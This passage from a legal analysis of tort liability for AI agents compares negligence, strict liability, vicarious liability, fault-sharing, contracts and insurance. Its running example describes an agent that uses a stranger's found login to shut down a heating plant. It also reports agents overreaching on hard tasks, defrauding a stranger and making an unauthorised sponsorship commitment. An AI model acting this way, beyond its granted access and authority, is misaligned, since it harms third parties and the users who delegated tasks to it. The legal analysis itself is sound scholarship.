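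If that presumption failed, the patient could rely on another by showing that technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and that the agent was likely to be defective. A court can presume causation on the same basis. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but it has to supply the evidence. This resembles the stronger of the two malfunction rules proposed for American negligence law, except that the presumption concerns the product's condition rather than the company's care.

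#### The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect

A European developer that says nobody could have predicted the malfunction would rely on the development-risk defence. It must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, not just that the company was unaware of it.

The 1985 directive has a similar defence, and courts have interpreted it narrowly. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, whatever the usual practice in the industry. METR's and AISI's published reports would clearly count as accessible knowledge, though a rival's unpublished tests might not.

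The English decision on the same defence in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) comes closest to the heating case. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood service knew that some donated blood carried the virus but could not tell which bags were infected. The High Court held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even if nobody could find the defect in a particular bag. AI companies similarly know that agents sometimes exceed their authority but cannot say which task will go wrong. If European courts follow this reasoning, the defence will protect a company from liability for a new kind of danger, but not for a known danger that appears unexpectedly.

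The company might answer that infected blood is a known defect, whereas "exceeding authority" covers many different behaviours, some of which nobody has seen. The outcome would then depend on how broadly the court describes the defect, just as foreseeability can depend on how broadly it describes the risk. But the company would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the behaviour, which would be hard because a test with a simulated building and a mailbox containing an old password might have revealed it.

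The new directive also extends the period that counts for this defence, which now refers to knowledge when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer controlled it. On the most natural reading, a developer running its own model must keep up with the science. If researchers published the danger in March and the agent shut down the plant in June, the developer could not rely on what was known in January. The wording leaves a company some room to argue otherwise, and courts have yet to interpret it.

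Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. States may keep such exclusions if they notify the Commission by December 9, 2026. If Finland keeps its rule, the patient in Helsinki could win even if nobody could have discovered the defect. Other states can introduce new exclusions only for specific categories of product, and must show that each one is proportionate and serves the public interest. A country that wanted to remove the defence for AI agents would also have to notify the Commission and wait up to six months for its opinion.

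## Liability without fault, and what each rule does to incentives

Even in Helsinki, the patient would have to prove that the product was defective or rely on a presumption that it was. Under a rule of pure strict liability, she and the clinic would only have to prove that the agent caused their losses, and the AI company could not avoid liability by showing that it had tested the model thoroughly. American courts already apply such a rule to harm caused by a few dangerous activities and by some animals. Gabriel Weil and another legal scholar, Renee Henson, want to extend it to some uses of AI.

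### Abnormally dangerous activities

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the neighbours' broken windows, however carefully he laid the charge. This strict liability goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts limits it to activities that are not in common usage and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

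The clinic's best evidence of carelessness is that a confirmation step would have prevented most shutdowns. The same evidence weakens a claim that the activity was abnormally dangerous, because that claim requires a high risk to remain despite reasonable care. In the earlier example, agents in thousands of buildings still injured five people a year after the company had taken reasonable care, but a court might well decide that this risk was not highly significant.

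The risk must also be foreseeable, so the AI company could again argue that nobody would have recognised it. Liability extends only to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a court applied section 20 to a model because it could help someone design a pathogen, the clinic could not use that ruling to recover damages for a cold building.

### Tigers, dogs and a first malfunction

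Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger. The Restatement makes the owner of a tiger strictly liable the first time it hurts someone, because tigers as a class are dangerous. A dog's owner is strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the dog had dangerous tendencies abnormal for its kind, and the injury resulted from those tendencies. (Many states have since made owners liable for dog bites by statute.)

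If courts treated AI models like tigers, a developer would pay for harm from even its model's first malfunction. Under the rule for dogs, it would pay only if it already had reason to know that the model tended to malfunction that way, perhaps from its own tests. Unlike a dog bite, which is evidence about one dog, a malfunction is evidence about every copy of the model, so one customer's accident would warn the developer about all of them.

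The rule for dogs traditionally does not impose strict liability for dangers that are normal for the kind of animal, so a bull's owner is not strictly liable if the bull is no more dangerous than other bulls. METR found that agents from several leading companies routinely overreached on hard tasks, so an AI company could argue that its agent's overreaching was also normal. A developer would then be strictly liable if its model was more dangerous than its rivals' models, but not if all the models were equally dangerous. Both rules cover only animals, so a court would have to extend one of them to software before it could apply to an AI agent.

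### Weil's argument

Weil argues on economic grounds that a company that releases a model it cannot fully predict or control puts strangers at risk, and will take more risk than is good for society if it does not pay for the resulting harm. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented.

The economist Steven Shavell has long argued that strict liability is better than negligence at controlling how much people engage in a dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan illustrates the point with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra distance puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call his choice careless. If the driver had to pay for every accident he caused, he would take the long route only when he valued the view more than the added danger.

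Weil treats the decision to release a dangerous AI model as a choice of this kind. Ramakrishnan replies that a jury can find the release itself careless, but this does not address how much people then use the model. No jury would find a company negligent for letting its agents run 1,000 buildings instead of 900. In the worked example, the five remaining injuries cost $2 million a year, and under negligence the victims bear that cost. Under strict liability, the company would pay it and raise its prices to cover it, and customers who gained little from the agent would stop using it.

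Weil also argues that under strict liability, claimants would not have to prove that a missing test would have prevented their injury. But courts relax that requirement most readily when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Ramakrishnan suggests that without such evidence, judges might examine causation more closely and dismiss some claims that would succeed today, though he calls this speculative.

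Strict liability deters too little when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. Weil proposes charging companies for these risks in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose a developer has $5 billion. Each year there is a 10% chance that a flaw in its model will cause an accident costing $2 million, and a 0.01% chance that the same flaw will cause a disaster costing $500 billion. The expected loss from the disaster is $50 million a year, but the company could pay only $5 billion, so its expected payment is $500,000 a year. Because the smaller accident has only a 10% chance of happening each year, a court would have to add $495 million in punitive damages to each $2 million award to make up the other $49.5 million.

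Existing law doesn't allow this. Punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a disaster that never happened. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution, and this one would be almost 250 times the compensation. Weil thinks courts could adopt strict liability on their own but that legislatures would probably have to change the law on punitive damages.

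His scheme also depends on small accidents happening first, and he accepts that it would work badly if disasters came without warning. A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one, so he would base the punitive award on how far the cheapest precaution against the small accident would also help prevent the large one.

### Henson's argument

*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) relies on the older Restatement (Second), which lists six factors: the degree of risk, the likely severity of the harm, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, whether the activity is common, whether it suits its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

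Henson applies these factors to software that hospitals use to select patients for extra care. A study of almost 50,000 patients found that Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected, but would have made up 46.5% if the software had selected patients by how ill they were. Henson thinks the first three factors arguably support strict liability. Support from the third is doubtful, because the researchers traced the bias to the software's use of past healthcare costs as a measure of need, which its makers could have changed.

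For AI, Henson would drop the factors on common usage and location and add a new one: that nobody could have foreseen the harm even with reasonable care. A court could impose strict liability on that finding alone. This would reverse the usual dispute over foreseeability. In the heating case, the clinic would win by showing that nobody could have foreseen the risk of a shutdown, and the AI company would benefit from arguing that a reasonable developer would have recognised it. The company could hardly argue this while also defending a negligence claim.

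Under Henson's proposal, victims could recover most easily for the wholly new kinds of harm that negligence leaves uncompensated. Developers could do least to prevent those harms, so making them pay can be justified only if they are better able than the victims to bear the loss or insure against it. She would limit the rule to injuries to people, land and property, which would exclude the clinic's lost income if that loss is purely economic.

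### Bills in the states

Rhode Island has twice considered a rule close to Weil's. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) would have made developers of very large models strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using them. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The developer would have been liable if the model did something that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime for an adult of sound mind, and neither the user nor any business that had modified the model intended or could reasonably have anticipated it. Senator Victoria Gu said in the General Assembly's *Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* that the bill was about accidental harm. BillTrack50 lists the Senate version as dead on June 20, 2025.

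The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) was a later, broader version that covered AI systems of any size and injuries to users as well as bystanders. But the developer would be strictly liable only if the model's conduct did not result from carelessness by the user or by a business that had modified the system. In the heating case, the clinic would therefore have to persuade the jury that both the manager and the software firm had taken care. It could still sue them for negligence in the alternative, but the jury could not accept both claims.

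Both bills were less strict than they sound, because a developer would escape strict liability if its model had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. A jury would judge what the model did instead of how the developer had trained it. The 2025 bill allowed this defence only against strict liability, but the 2026 bill made it an absolute defence, even to an ordinary negligence claim. Under the 2026 bill, a developer that had skipped every test could avoid paying for a wrong diagnosis by showing that a careful doctor might have made the same mistake, which would leave the patient worse off than under existing law. That bill also applied the defence to a "covered model", a term it no longer defined.

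Business groups opposed both versions. Gilrein (2026), writing for TechNet, objected that strict liability typically applies to inherently dangerous activities, not general-purpose technology. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) said that the original developer has little or no visibility into or control over what a deployer does with its model. That is a good point when the weights are published, but a weaker one when the developer runs the model on its own servers. The 2026 bill failed (Castro, 2026).

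A New Jersey bill, A5607, would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care, according to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. The bill was still in committee in late October 2026. It would not help the clinic or the patient, because neither was a user. California bars defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, but Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out that this does not create strict liability.

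### Whether courts could extend the category themselves

Without a statute, a claimant seeking liability without fault would have to show that the activity is not in common usage. That may be hard for software like Henson's example, which hospitals and insurers already apply to about 200 million Americans a year. Henson answers that people cannot have accepted the risks of something they don't notice, and cites a Pew survey in which only 30% of Americans recognised all six examples of everyday AI. Weil answers more directly that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that hardly anyone does it.

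A comment in the Restatement weighs against Weil's answer. It treats supplying electricity as common usage because the wires reach most buildings, even if only one company supplies the town. General-purpose models are moving toward common usage too. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous capabilities will probably spread as more companies, including foreign ones, learn to build such models. Shavell thinks the law should not confine strict liability to uncommon activities, but a court that follows section 20 has to apply that condition.

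Another obstacle is that courts impose this kind of liability on people who use dangerous things and seldom on those who sell them. The Restatement's commentary on guns says that selling them is not itself dangerous, but using them improperly is. That reasoning fits misuse of an AI model much better than malfunction. The manager did not misuse the agent when she asked for a lower heating bill. If the developer ran the model on its own servers, it also resembles a blasting contractor more than a dynamite shop, because its computers carried out every step that led to the shutdown. A developer that publishes the weights is closer to the shop.

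Weil and Henson could narrow the rule to models with abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could tell which models qualify. A model that can attack a power grid unaided might, but he sees no obvious way to classify one that only finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. He thinks these models differ in how much risk they create and what justifies it, which a jury would already consider under negligence. The narrower rule would also not cover most ordinary accidents, including the clinic's.

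### Benefits that developers do not capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection in principle is that strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, although it receives only some of the benefits it creates. Suppose that each year the heating agents earn the AI company $1 million and cut pollution, a benefit worth $3 million to people who pay nothing for it. They also cause $2 million of injuries a year, even though the company takes reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company would lose $1 million a year and withdraw the agents, although they do $2 million more good than harm. Under negligence, it wouldn't have to pay for the injuries, so it would keep selling the agents.

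Some judges have had little sympathy for this argument. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English court said that a dangerous machine whose profits cannot cover the damage it does "ought to be suppressed". Ramakrishnan replies that in real markets liability can drive out useful products too, and thinks it has probably done so with some vaccines.

Shavell would keep strict liability and have the government pay for the outside benefits. With a $3 million subsidy, the company in the example would make $2 million a year and stay in business. Weil likewise suggests grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could work out the right subsidy for a technology with so many uses. He also argues that a general subsidy would not remove the incentive to withhold useful answers. A developer that had to pay whenever someone used its model's answer to take an overdose would want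 the model to refuse questions about safe doses. It would receive the subsidy whether or not the model answered, so only a subsidy tied to particular answers would help.

This objection is strong against strict liability for misuse but much weaker for malfunctions, because nobody benefits when an agent uses a stranger's login. Ramakrishnan largely accepts this and says a strict rule limited to clear malfunctions could avoid most of the problem. He still prefers his malfunction rule within negligence, partly because of what happens when a company cannot pay.

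### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that must choose between a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable release with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Either accident would bankrupt it, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it might avoid bankruptcy by persuading a jury that it took care. He adds that the company's lawyers could use this argument to win support for more testing.

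His more detailed example, described earlier, has three safety programmes and a possible loss of $200 billion. The developer has $5 billion in assets. If each programme's price is its total cost, the basic programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of losing the $5 billion, which adds an expected $50 million. The table gives the developer's expected cost for each choice, in millions of dollars.

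| Programme (price; remaining risk) | Strict liability | Negligence, if care requires the advanced programme | Negligence, if care requires the comprehensive programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($0; 2%) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic ($10 million; 1%) | **60** | 60 | **60** |
| Advanced ($50 million; 0.5%) | 75 | **50** | 75 |
| Comprehensive ($200 million; 0.1%) | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced programme if a court would accept that as reasonable care, because it then pays $50 million for the programme and owes nothing after a disaster. That choice halves the risk compared with strict liability.

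But Hand's formula requires the comprehensive programme. If the court insists on that, the developer can comply for $200 million, or buy the basic programme and accept that it will be liable, at an expected cost of only $60 million. It will choose the basic programme, just as it would under strict liability. This qualifies Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programmes. Because this company has only $5 billion to lose, no verdict could make the comprehensive programme worth its price to the company, and it would take more precautions if the court set the standard too low than if the court set it correctly.

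If the standard of care requires the comprehensive programme, a developer will choose that programme under negligence once its assets exceed $30 billion, but under strict liability only once they exceed $37.5 billion. Negligence does better between those figures, and the two rules lead to the same choice outside them.

Real juries are also less predictable than those in the table. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the incentive depends on how closely verdicts follow the actual reduction in risk. If a jury is certain to condemn the basic programme, the $5 billion developer gains from buying the advanced one only when a jury is less than 40% likely to condemn that too.

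### Whether companies would look for the danger

Companies may avoid testing their models because the results could help claimants. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve this only partly, at best. Claimants would no longer need evidence of carelessness to establish liability, but they could still use it to seek punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish those, but he thinks companies would then have too little reason to take care.

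He also argues that strict liability would make evidence of causation more damaging, because claimants would need to prove little else. Suppose a developer publishes its model's weights and a criminal uses a downloaded copy for a cyberattack. The victims may never find out which model the criminal used, whereas a developer that ran the model itself might have logs showing it. Both rules therefore reward publishing the weights, the riskier form of release. Under negligence, a jury might find the developer at fault for publishing them without good reason, but under strict liability nothing offsets the advantage of having less evidence to find.

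Yet strict liability encourages companies to learn how to prevent injuries, an advantage that Ramakrishnan gives little weight. If the company in the worked example had to pay for every injury, it would commission the study of how often its agents injure people, because the study could save it money. Under negligence, it would pay only if a jury found it careless, so it might prefer not to know the injury rate.

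Which rule encourages more investigation therefore depends on whether victims can trace their injuries without the company's help. The clinic probably could, because the software firm would have the agent's log and the plant would have its own records, but victims of a downloaded model often could not. If courts extended the rule for dogs to models, it would encourage less investigation than either, because a developer would become strictly liable by discovering a dangerous tendency in testing. Courts could reduce that problem by asking what the developer had reason to know, as the Restatement does.

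Neither strict liability nor negligence gives a company much reason to share what it finds with rivals or the public. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law cannot solve this alone, and wants a regulator or independent experts to make sure developers investigate.

### Insurance

Insurance could reduce both problems, because an insurer has more money than a small developer and wants to know the risk before it sells a policy. Weil wants legislatures to require liability insurance for training and deploying advanced models, with higher coverage for more dangerous capabilities. A company could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the company could afford. He sees this as a safeguard against executives who underestimate the danger.

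Henson would copy the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made private nuclear power insurable in the United States. Under the Act, each operator must buy its own insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, every licensed operator contributes a share, up to a limit. For the most serious accidents, operators also give up their usual defences, so victims need to prove only causation and loss.

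A similar pool for AI would pay victims more reliably than a bankrupt developer could. But its cap would weaken the incentive to take care, just as limited assets do. A company that caused $200 billion of damage would pay only its own premiums and its share of the pool, and its rivals would pay much of the rest. The pool would need an insurer or regulator that could exclude careless developers.

Ramakrishnan is less confident that insurers could price the risk, because a general-purpose model has so many possible uses. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's highest court refused to make the manufacturers of non-defective components liable for other companies' dangerous products, partly because it doubted that the manufacturers could insure against such unknown hazards.

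Some insurers have begun to limit their exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. It assesses how well each tool works before offering cover.

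These policies matter most for the software firm in the heating case, which is small and may have few assets. If the firm's general policy contains one of the new exclusions, the clinic could win in negligence or strict liability and still collect very little from the firm.

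## Who answers for the model: developer, deployer or user

If the software firm cannot pay, the clinic will look for a defendant who can. Vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for a wrong that another committed, already gives the clinic more defendants to choose from. A property company that employs the manager must pay for harm she carelessly causes at work, and the AI company must do the same for its engineers, even if neither company did anything wrong itself.

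Those rules concern human employees. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), AI systems are objects rather than legal persons wherever the law has ruled on their status, and when an object causes harm, modern law traces responsibility back to a person. The clinic therefore has no obvious way to make anyone vicariously liable for what the agent did.

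### Treating the model like an employee

In agency law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that AI is better compared to an agent than to a product, animal, electronic person or slave. Courts could then apply respondeat superior, the rule that makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit on the job. Several other scholars have made similar proposals. Ramakrishnan describes them as making users and developers liable whenever an AI system does something that would be a tort if the system were a legal person.

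The best argument for this is that a business should not escape liability by replacing a person with software. If the property company's caretaker had used the engineer's login to shut down the plant, the company would have to pay for his carelessness. If the company replaces him with an agent that does the same thing, the clinic has to show that some person was careless to recover its losses. Such cases may become common. Brady's *Beyond Respondeat Superior* cites a 2025 survey in which almost 40% of companies aimed to replace parts of their workforce with AI.

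Vicarious liability also gives employers a reason to choose and supervise their staff carefully. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. This is a better argument against holding the manager liable than against holding the AI company liable, because only the company can retrain the model.

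It is also unclear who the employer would be. The heating agent works towards the manager's goal, follows the software firm's standing instructions and behaves as the AI company trained it to. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that current agency law cannot deal with an AI agent's "shadow principals", but would adapt it rather than abandon it. Courts have occasionally faced a similar problem with human workers. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the English Court of Appeal held two businesses vicariously liable for a worker who carelessly flooded a factory, because both were entitled to control his work.

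### Harm done for the task and harm done on a frolic

An employer is liable only for torts within the scope of employment. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an act falls outside that scope if it is part of an "independent course of conduct" that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Lawyers call a minor deviation from the job a detour and a substantial departure a frolic. The employer remains liable for a detour but not for a frolic.

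The shutdown would fall within the scope of employment even though nobody had permitted it, because the manager had asked the agent to lower the bill and it turned off the plant to do so. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co.* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus although his employer had forbidden drivers to do so. The employer still had to pay, because the driver had done it to win passengers.

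In a contrasting example from Ramakrishnan, a user asks an agent to buy party supplies, and while browsing the web the agent starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds him. If the fraud had been closely related to the shopping, a court could plausibly hold the user and the developer vicariously liable. Ramakrishnan thinks that holding them liable for an unrelated fraud would stretch the doctrine too far. The stranger would therefore have no vicarious claim, although he lost his money to the same kind of malfunction.

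A court would also struggle to tell whether an agent was on a frolic. A delivery driver who abandons his route to visit a friend is acting for his own purpose, but an AI agent has no private life from which such a purpose could come. If the log shows that the shopping agent committed the fraud to stay within the party budget, the fraud served the user's purpose. If the log records no reason, the court would have to guess at the purpose.

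Some courts have used a wider test, which would help the stranger. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship turned the wheels that controlled a dry dock's valves, flooding the dock. He was not acting to serve the Coast Guard, but the Second Circuit held the government liable because damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of its activity. The stranger could similarly argue that fraud is a characteristic risk of sending an agent to deal with people online. That connection would be harder to prove than the one between the shutdown and the heating bill. Many courts also still require that the employee meant to serve the employer.

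### Ramakrishnan's other objections

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up control of the copies. If it took no care to stop the model from making false accusations, and a copy on a user's computer outputs a false statement that a man is a convicted arsonist, Ramakrishnan thinks the man should plausibly have a claim against the developer. But the copy is no longer working for the developer, just as a young person trained by a charity is not working for the charity when he later injures someone in another job.

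Vicarious liability therefore cannot replace negligence, but courts need not reject it for that reason. The man could still sue the developer for its own carelessness, and the user might be vicariously liable for the copy he was running. The objection is weaker still in the heating case, because the AI company runs the model on its own servers.

A more serious difficulty is that vicarious liability for carelessness requires a standard of care for the model. Mihailis Diamantis and others have proposed comparing a model's error rate with that of people or other AI systems doing the same work. Ramakrishnan imagines nearly all competent doctors using one model to diagnose an illness. If the model misdiagnosed a patient, a court that compared its error rate with the doctors' would largely be comparing the model with itself, so the court would never find the model negligent.

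General-purpose models make the comparison harder. No human job matches the work of an assistant that runs an entire house, so a court would have to compare the assistant with other AI systems. It would then have to decide whether to include only models of similar design or computing power, only those doing the same task, or complete agents with their software tools. If a deployer built the tools, it is hard to see why the deployer's work should set the standard for the developer. Ramakrishnan sees no principled answer to these questions.

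In the heating case, however, a court could judge the act without calculating an error rate. A caretaker who used a stranger's login to switch off machinery, without checking what else it served, would obviously be careless. Under Rhode Island's failed bills, jurors would have compared the AI in this way with a human doing the same job. That comparison works when an agent does a recognisable human job, but not when a household assistant burns down a house without making any decision that a jury could examine.

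O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents, which they compare to the invention of corporate personhood. The agent itself could then break the law, as vicarious liability normally requires, but a court would still need to decide how careful a model must be.

Ramakrishnan also argues that the rule would make liability depend on irrelevant details of design. In his earlier example, a user eats a poisonous mushroom after a model calls it edible. If the model invented the answer, a court might compare the model to a professional who made up information for a client, and hold the developer vicariously liable. If the model copied the answer from a faulty database the developer had attached, the court would have to ask whether the model should have distrusted its own developer. If not, the model was not negligent, and the developer would not be vicariously liable even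 though the developer had supplied the bad information.

A user might tell a chatbot something that suggests she is suicidal, then a week later ask a different chatbot on the same website about tall buildings nearby and get an answer. Because the second chatbot had no access to the earlier conversation, the developer would face less vicarious liability than if she had used the same chatbot both times. Liability should instead depend on whether the developer ought to have noticed the warning signs and acted on them across all its models.

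Vicarious liability could influence how developers protect the public. A developer might reduce cyberattacks by training its model to refuse suspicious requests, or by checking users' identities before giving them a version that answers freely. Even if identity checks worked better, vicarious liability would give the developer some reason to prefer training, because only training makes the model's own behavior appear careful.

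An employer's liability for a human employee's mistake already depends on whether the employee was at fault. A hospital is vicariously liable if its doctor invents a dose. If the doctor reasonably relies on a misprinted table, the hospital is liable only if someone was careless in supplying the table. Someone harmed because of the faulty mushroom database could likewise sue the developer for negligence. But courts have a reason to ask whether a doctor was at fault, since she may have to pay damages or lose her licence. A model can't pay damages or lose a licence, so there is less reason to make a victim's compensation depend on whether it behaved reasonably.

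A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. Courts could impose vicarious liability only when a model did something that would be an intentional tort if a person did it. Ramakrishnan accepts that this poses little conceptual difficulty. Gervais and Nay, in work that Jones Walker summarises, point out that courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. The rule would also cover some losses that negligence law excludes, such as money lost to fraud. But unlike Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule for negligence, it would make the AI company pay even if the company could show from its records that it had taken every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan would rather extend negligence, partly because a careless testing firm or data supplier could not plausibly count as the model's employer.

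### Dividing the fault

Until courts or legislatures adopt one of these proposals, the clinic and the patient must base their cases mainly on each business's own conduct. Most American states use comparative fault, under which the jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility. Jurors consider how dangerous each party's conduct was, how much it knew about the danger and how closely its conduct was connected with the harm.

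Suppose the patient's losses are $100,000 and the jury puts 50% of the fault on the software firm, 30% on the AI company and 20% on the manager. If all three can pay, each normally ends up paying its share. If the firm has no money, state law determines who bears its $50,000 share.

| Rule | AI company's final cost | Manager's final cost | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability: each defendant owes only its own share | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
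| Several liability, with the firm's share divided between the others | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability: each defendant owes the whole sum | $80,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

In the last row, the patient collects all the damages from the AI company, which then recovers $20,000 from the manager through a claim called contribution. Many states mix these rules. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

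A victim's own carelessness can also reduce the damages it recovers. If the spoiled medicine was worth $40,000 and the clinic was 20% at fault because its staff ignored a refrigerator alarm, the clinic would recover $32,000. In many states it would recover nothing if it was mostly at fault, and in a few it would recover nothing if it was careless at all.

The agent should not receive a percentage of the fault, because it cannot pay. Jurors may be tempted to give it one, judging by Carro and Lagnado's experiments. Under several liability, every percentage point given to the agent would reduce the patient's compensation.

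#### The user who grants broad permissions

The manager's share should depend on how well she understood the access she was giving. Yao describes the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He said he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that a general request for access to the event did not authorise such a large commitment, but that Heyneman would have been partly at fault if he had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to spend.

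A manager who clicked "connect your mailbox" during installation is less at fault than one who had read that the agent might use any password it found. If the second manager then chose a mode in which the agent never asked for approval, her share of the fault should be larger still. Yao would count such an informed, specific choice against the user, but would not treat it as permission for the agent to do anything at all to third parties.

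A user's carelessness does not automatically excuse the businesses that supplied the agent. Lawfare notes that users often contribute to harm from AI, but that some courts have still held social media platforms responsible for leaving out safety features that would have protected users.

#### The deployer who removes safeguards

Suppose the AI company's agent normally asks for permission before entering a new system, and the software firm turns this safeguard off because its customers dislike the interruptions. The firm is mostly at fault, because the safeguard would have prevented the shutdown. The AI company might still share some of the fault if it knew that many of its own customers turned the safeguard off, or if it never explained what the safeguard prevented.

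If the company had published the weights, someone else could have removed the safeguards with further training and posted the altered model online. Ramakrishnan finds it much less clear that the original developer should pay in that case. He warns that allowing such claims could heavily burden open release and might make it too expensive.

#### The developer who released the model

The AI company's share of liability should depend partly on what it told the firm that deployed the model and the manager who used it. If the company's tests had shown the model using logins it found, and the company did not disclose the results, the firm and the manager would have had little reason to guard against that. If the company had published the results and offered a setting that prevented the behaviour, a firm that ignored the setting would be more at fault than the company.

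Other suppliers may also have contributed to the harm, such as an outside company that tested the model, a training-data supplier or the cloud provider that ran it. Ramakrishnan thinks they should arguably be liable only for gross negligence or recklessness, and that non-profit safety testers should perhaps be immune. Otherwise, a small testing group that missed the danger could have to pay part of a very large damages award.

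### What contracts can change

The parties in the heating case probably agreed in advance who would bear certain losses. The AI company's terms might limit its liability to the fees the firm paid in the previous year, forbid use with safety-critical equipment, and include an indemnity, a promise to reimburse another party for what it has to pay. The firm's terms with its customers might contain similar clauses.

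None of these terms binds the patient or the clinic, because neither agreed to them. If the AI company owes the patient $30,000, it must pay her even if the firm has promised to reimburse it. This indemnity raises the firm's total cost from $50,000 to $80,000. If the firm is insolvent, the AI company will recover little of the $30,000 and bear the rest itself.

Contracts can still indirectly harm people who aren't party to them. A developer that expects its customers to reimburse it has less reason to make its model safer. If the firm is small, the AI company's claim for reimbursement can also reduce the money left to pay the clinic. Tschider argues that contractual limits on liability distance the makers of AI products from the harm those products cause, and make claimants less likely to recover compensation.

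The terms may also serve as evidence. A clause forbidding use with heating equipment would help the AI company show that the firm was careless. It would help much less if the AI company's salespeople had recommended the agent for managing buildings.

A victim who did sign the contract is in a weaker position. If the cold had ruined goods that the manager's company kept in the building, a liability cap might prevent the company from recovering their full value from the firm. The law restricts such clauses. In England, a business cannot use a contract to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and American courts often refuse to enforce a clause that excuses gross negligence. The EU's new product liability directive bars manufacturers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person under the directive.

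### Herbosch: who chose to rely on the agent

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) considers how liability rules should influence the people involved, and distinguishes those who chose to rely on an agent from outsiders who did not. A client who replaces his lawyer with an AI tool chose to rely on it, unlike a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car or a patient who doesn't know that her doctor used AI to read a scan.

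People who choose to rely on an agent can protect themselves by checking its work or not using it. If they knew all the risks, the law could leave them to bear their own losses, and they would buy better tools. But a developer cannot fully inform customers about a model whose behavior it cannot fully predict. Herbosch would therefore hold developers of highly complex systems liable without fault, and reduce a customer's compensation if the customer was careless.

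Outsiders usually can't protect themselves, so leaving the loss with them would not prevent any accidents. Herbosch would let them claim against both the developer, which would be strictly liable, and the deployer, whose liability would depend on how well it could judge the risk. In simple cases, where the deployer had all the relevant information, its liability might come close to strict liability too. He suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies cover part of the cost where AI brings wide benefits that these businesses cannot charge for.

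In the heating case, the clinic and the patient are outsiders. The manager chose to rely on the agent but could not easily judge its risks. The software firm chose to rely on the AI company's model, then sold the manager a product that she relied on. It had better information than she did, so it should bear more of the loss. Herbosch rejects vicarious liability for AI agents as "misplaced" because he regards them as tools.

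### Yao: where the agent left its task

Yao's framework in *Acting with AI* starts with the harmful step instead of the victim. It uses five variables that courts already consider: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and deviation from the assigned task. Yao justifies this choice using the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains joint action by how people's plans fit together.

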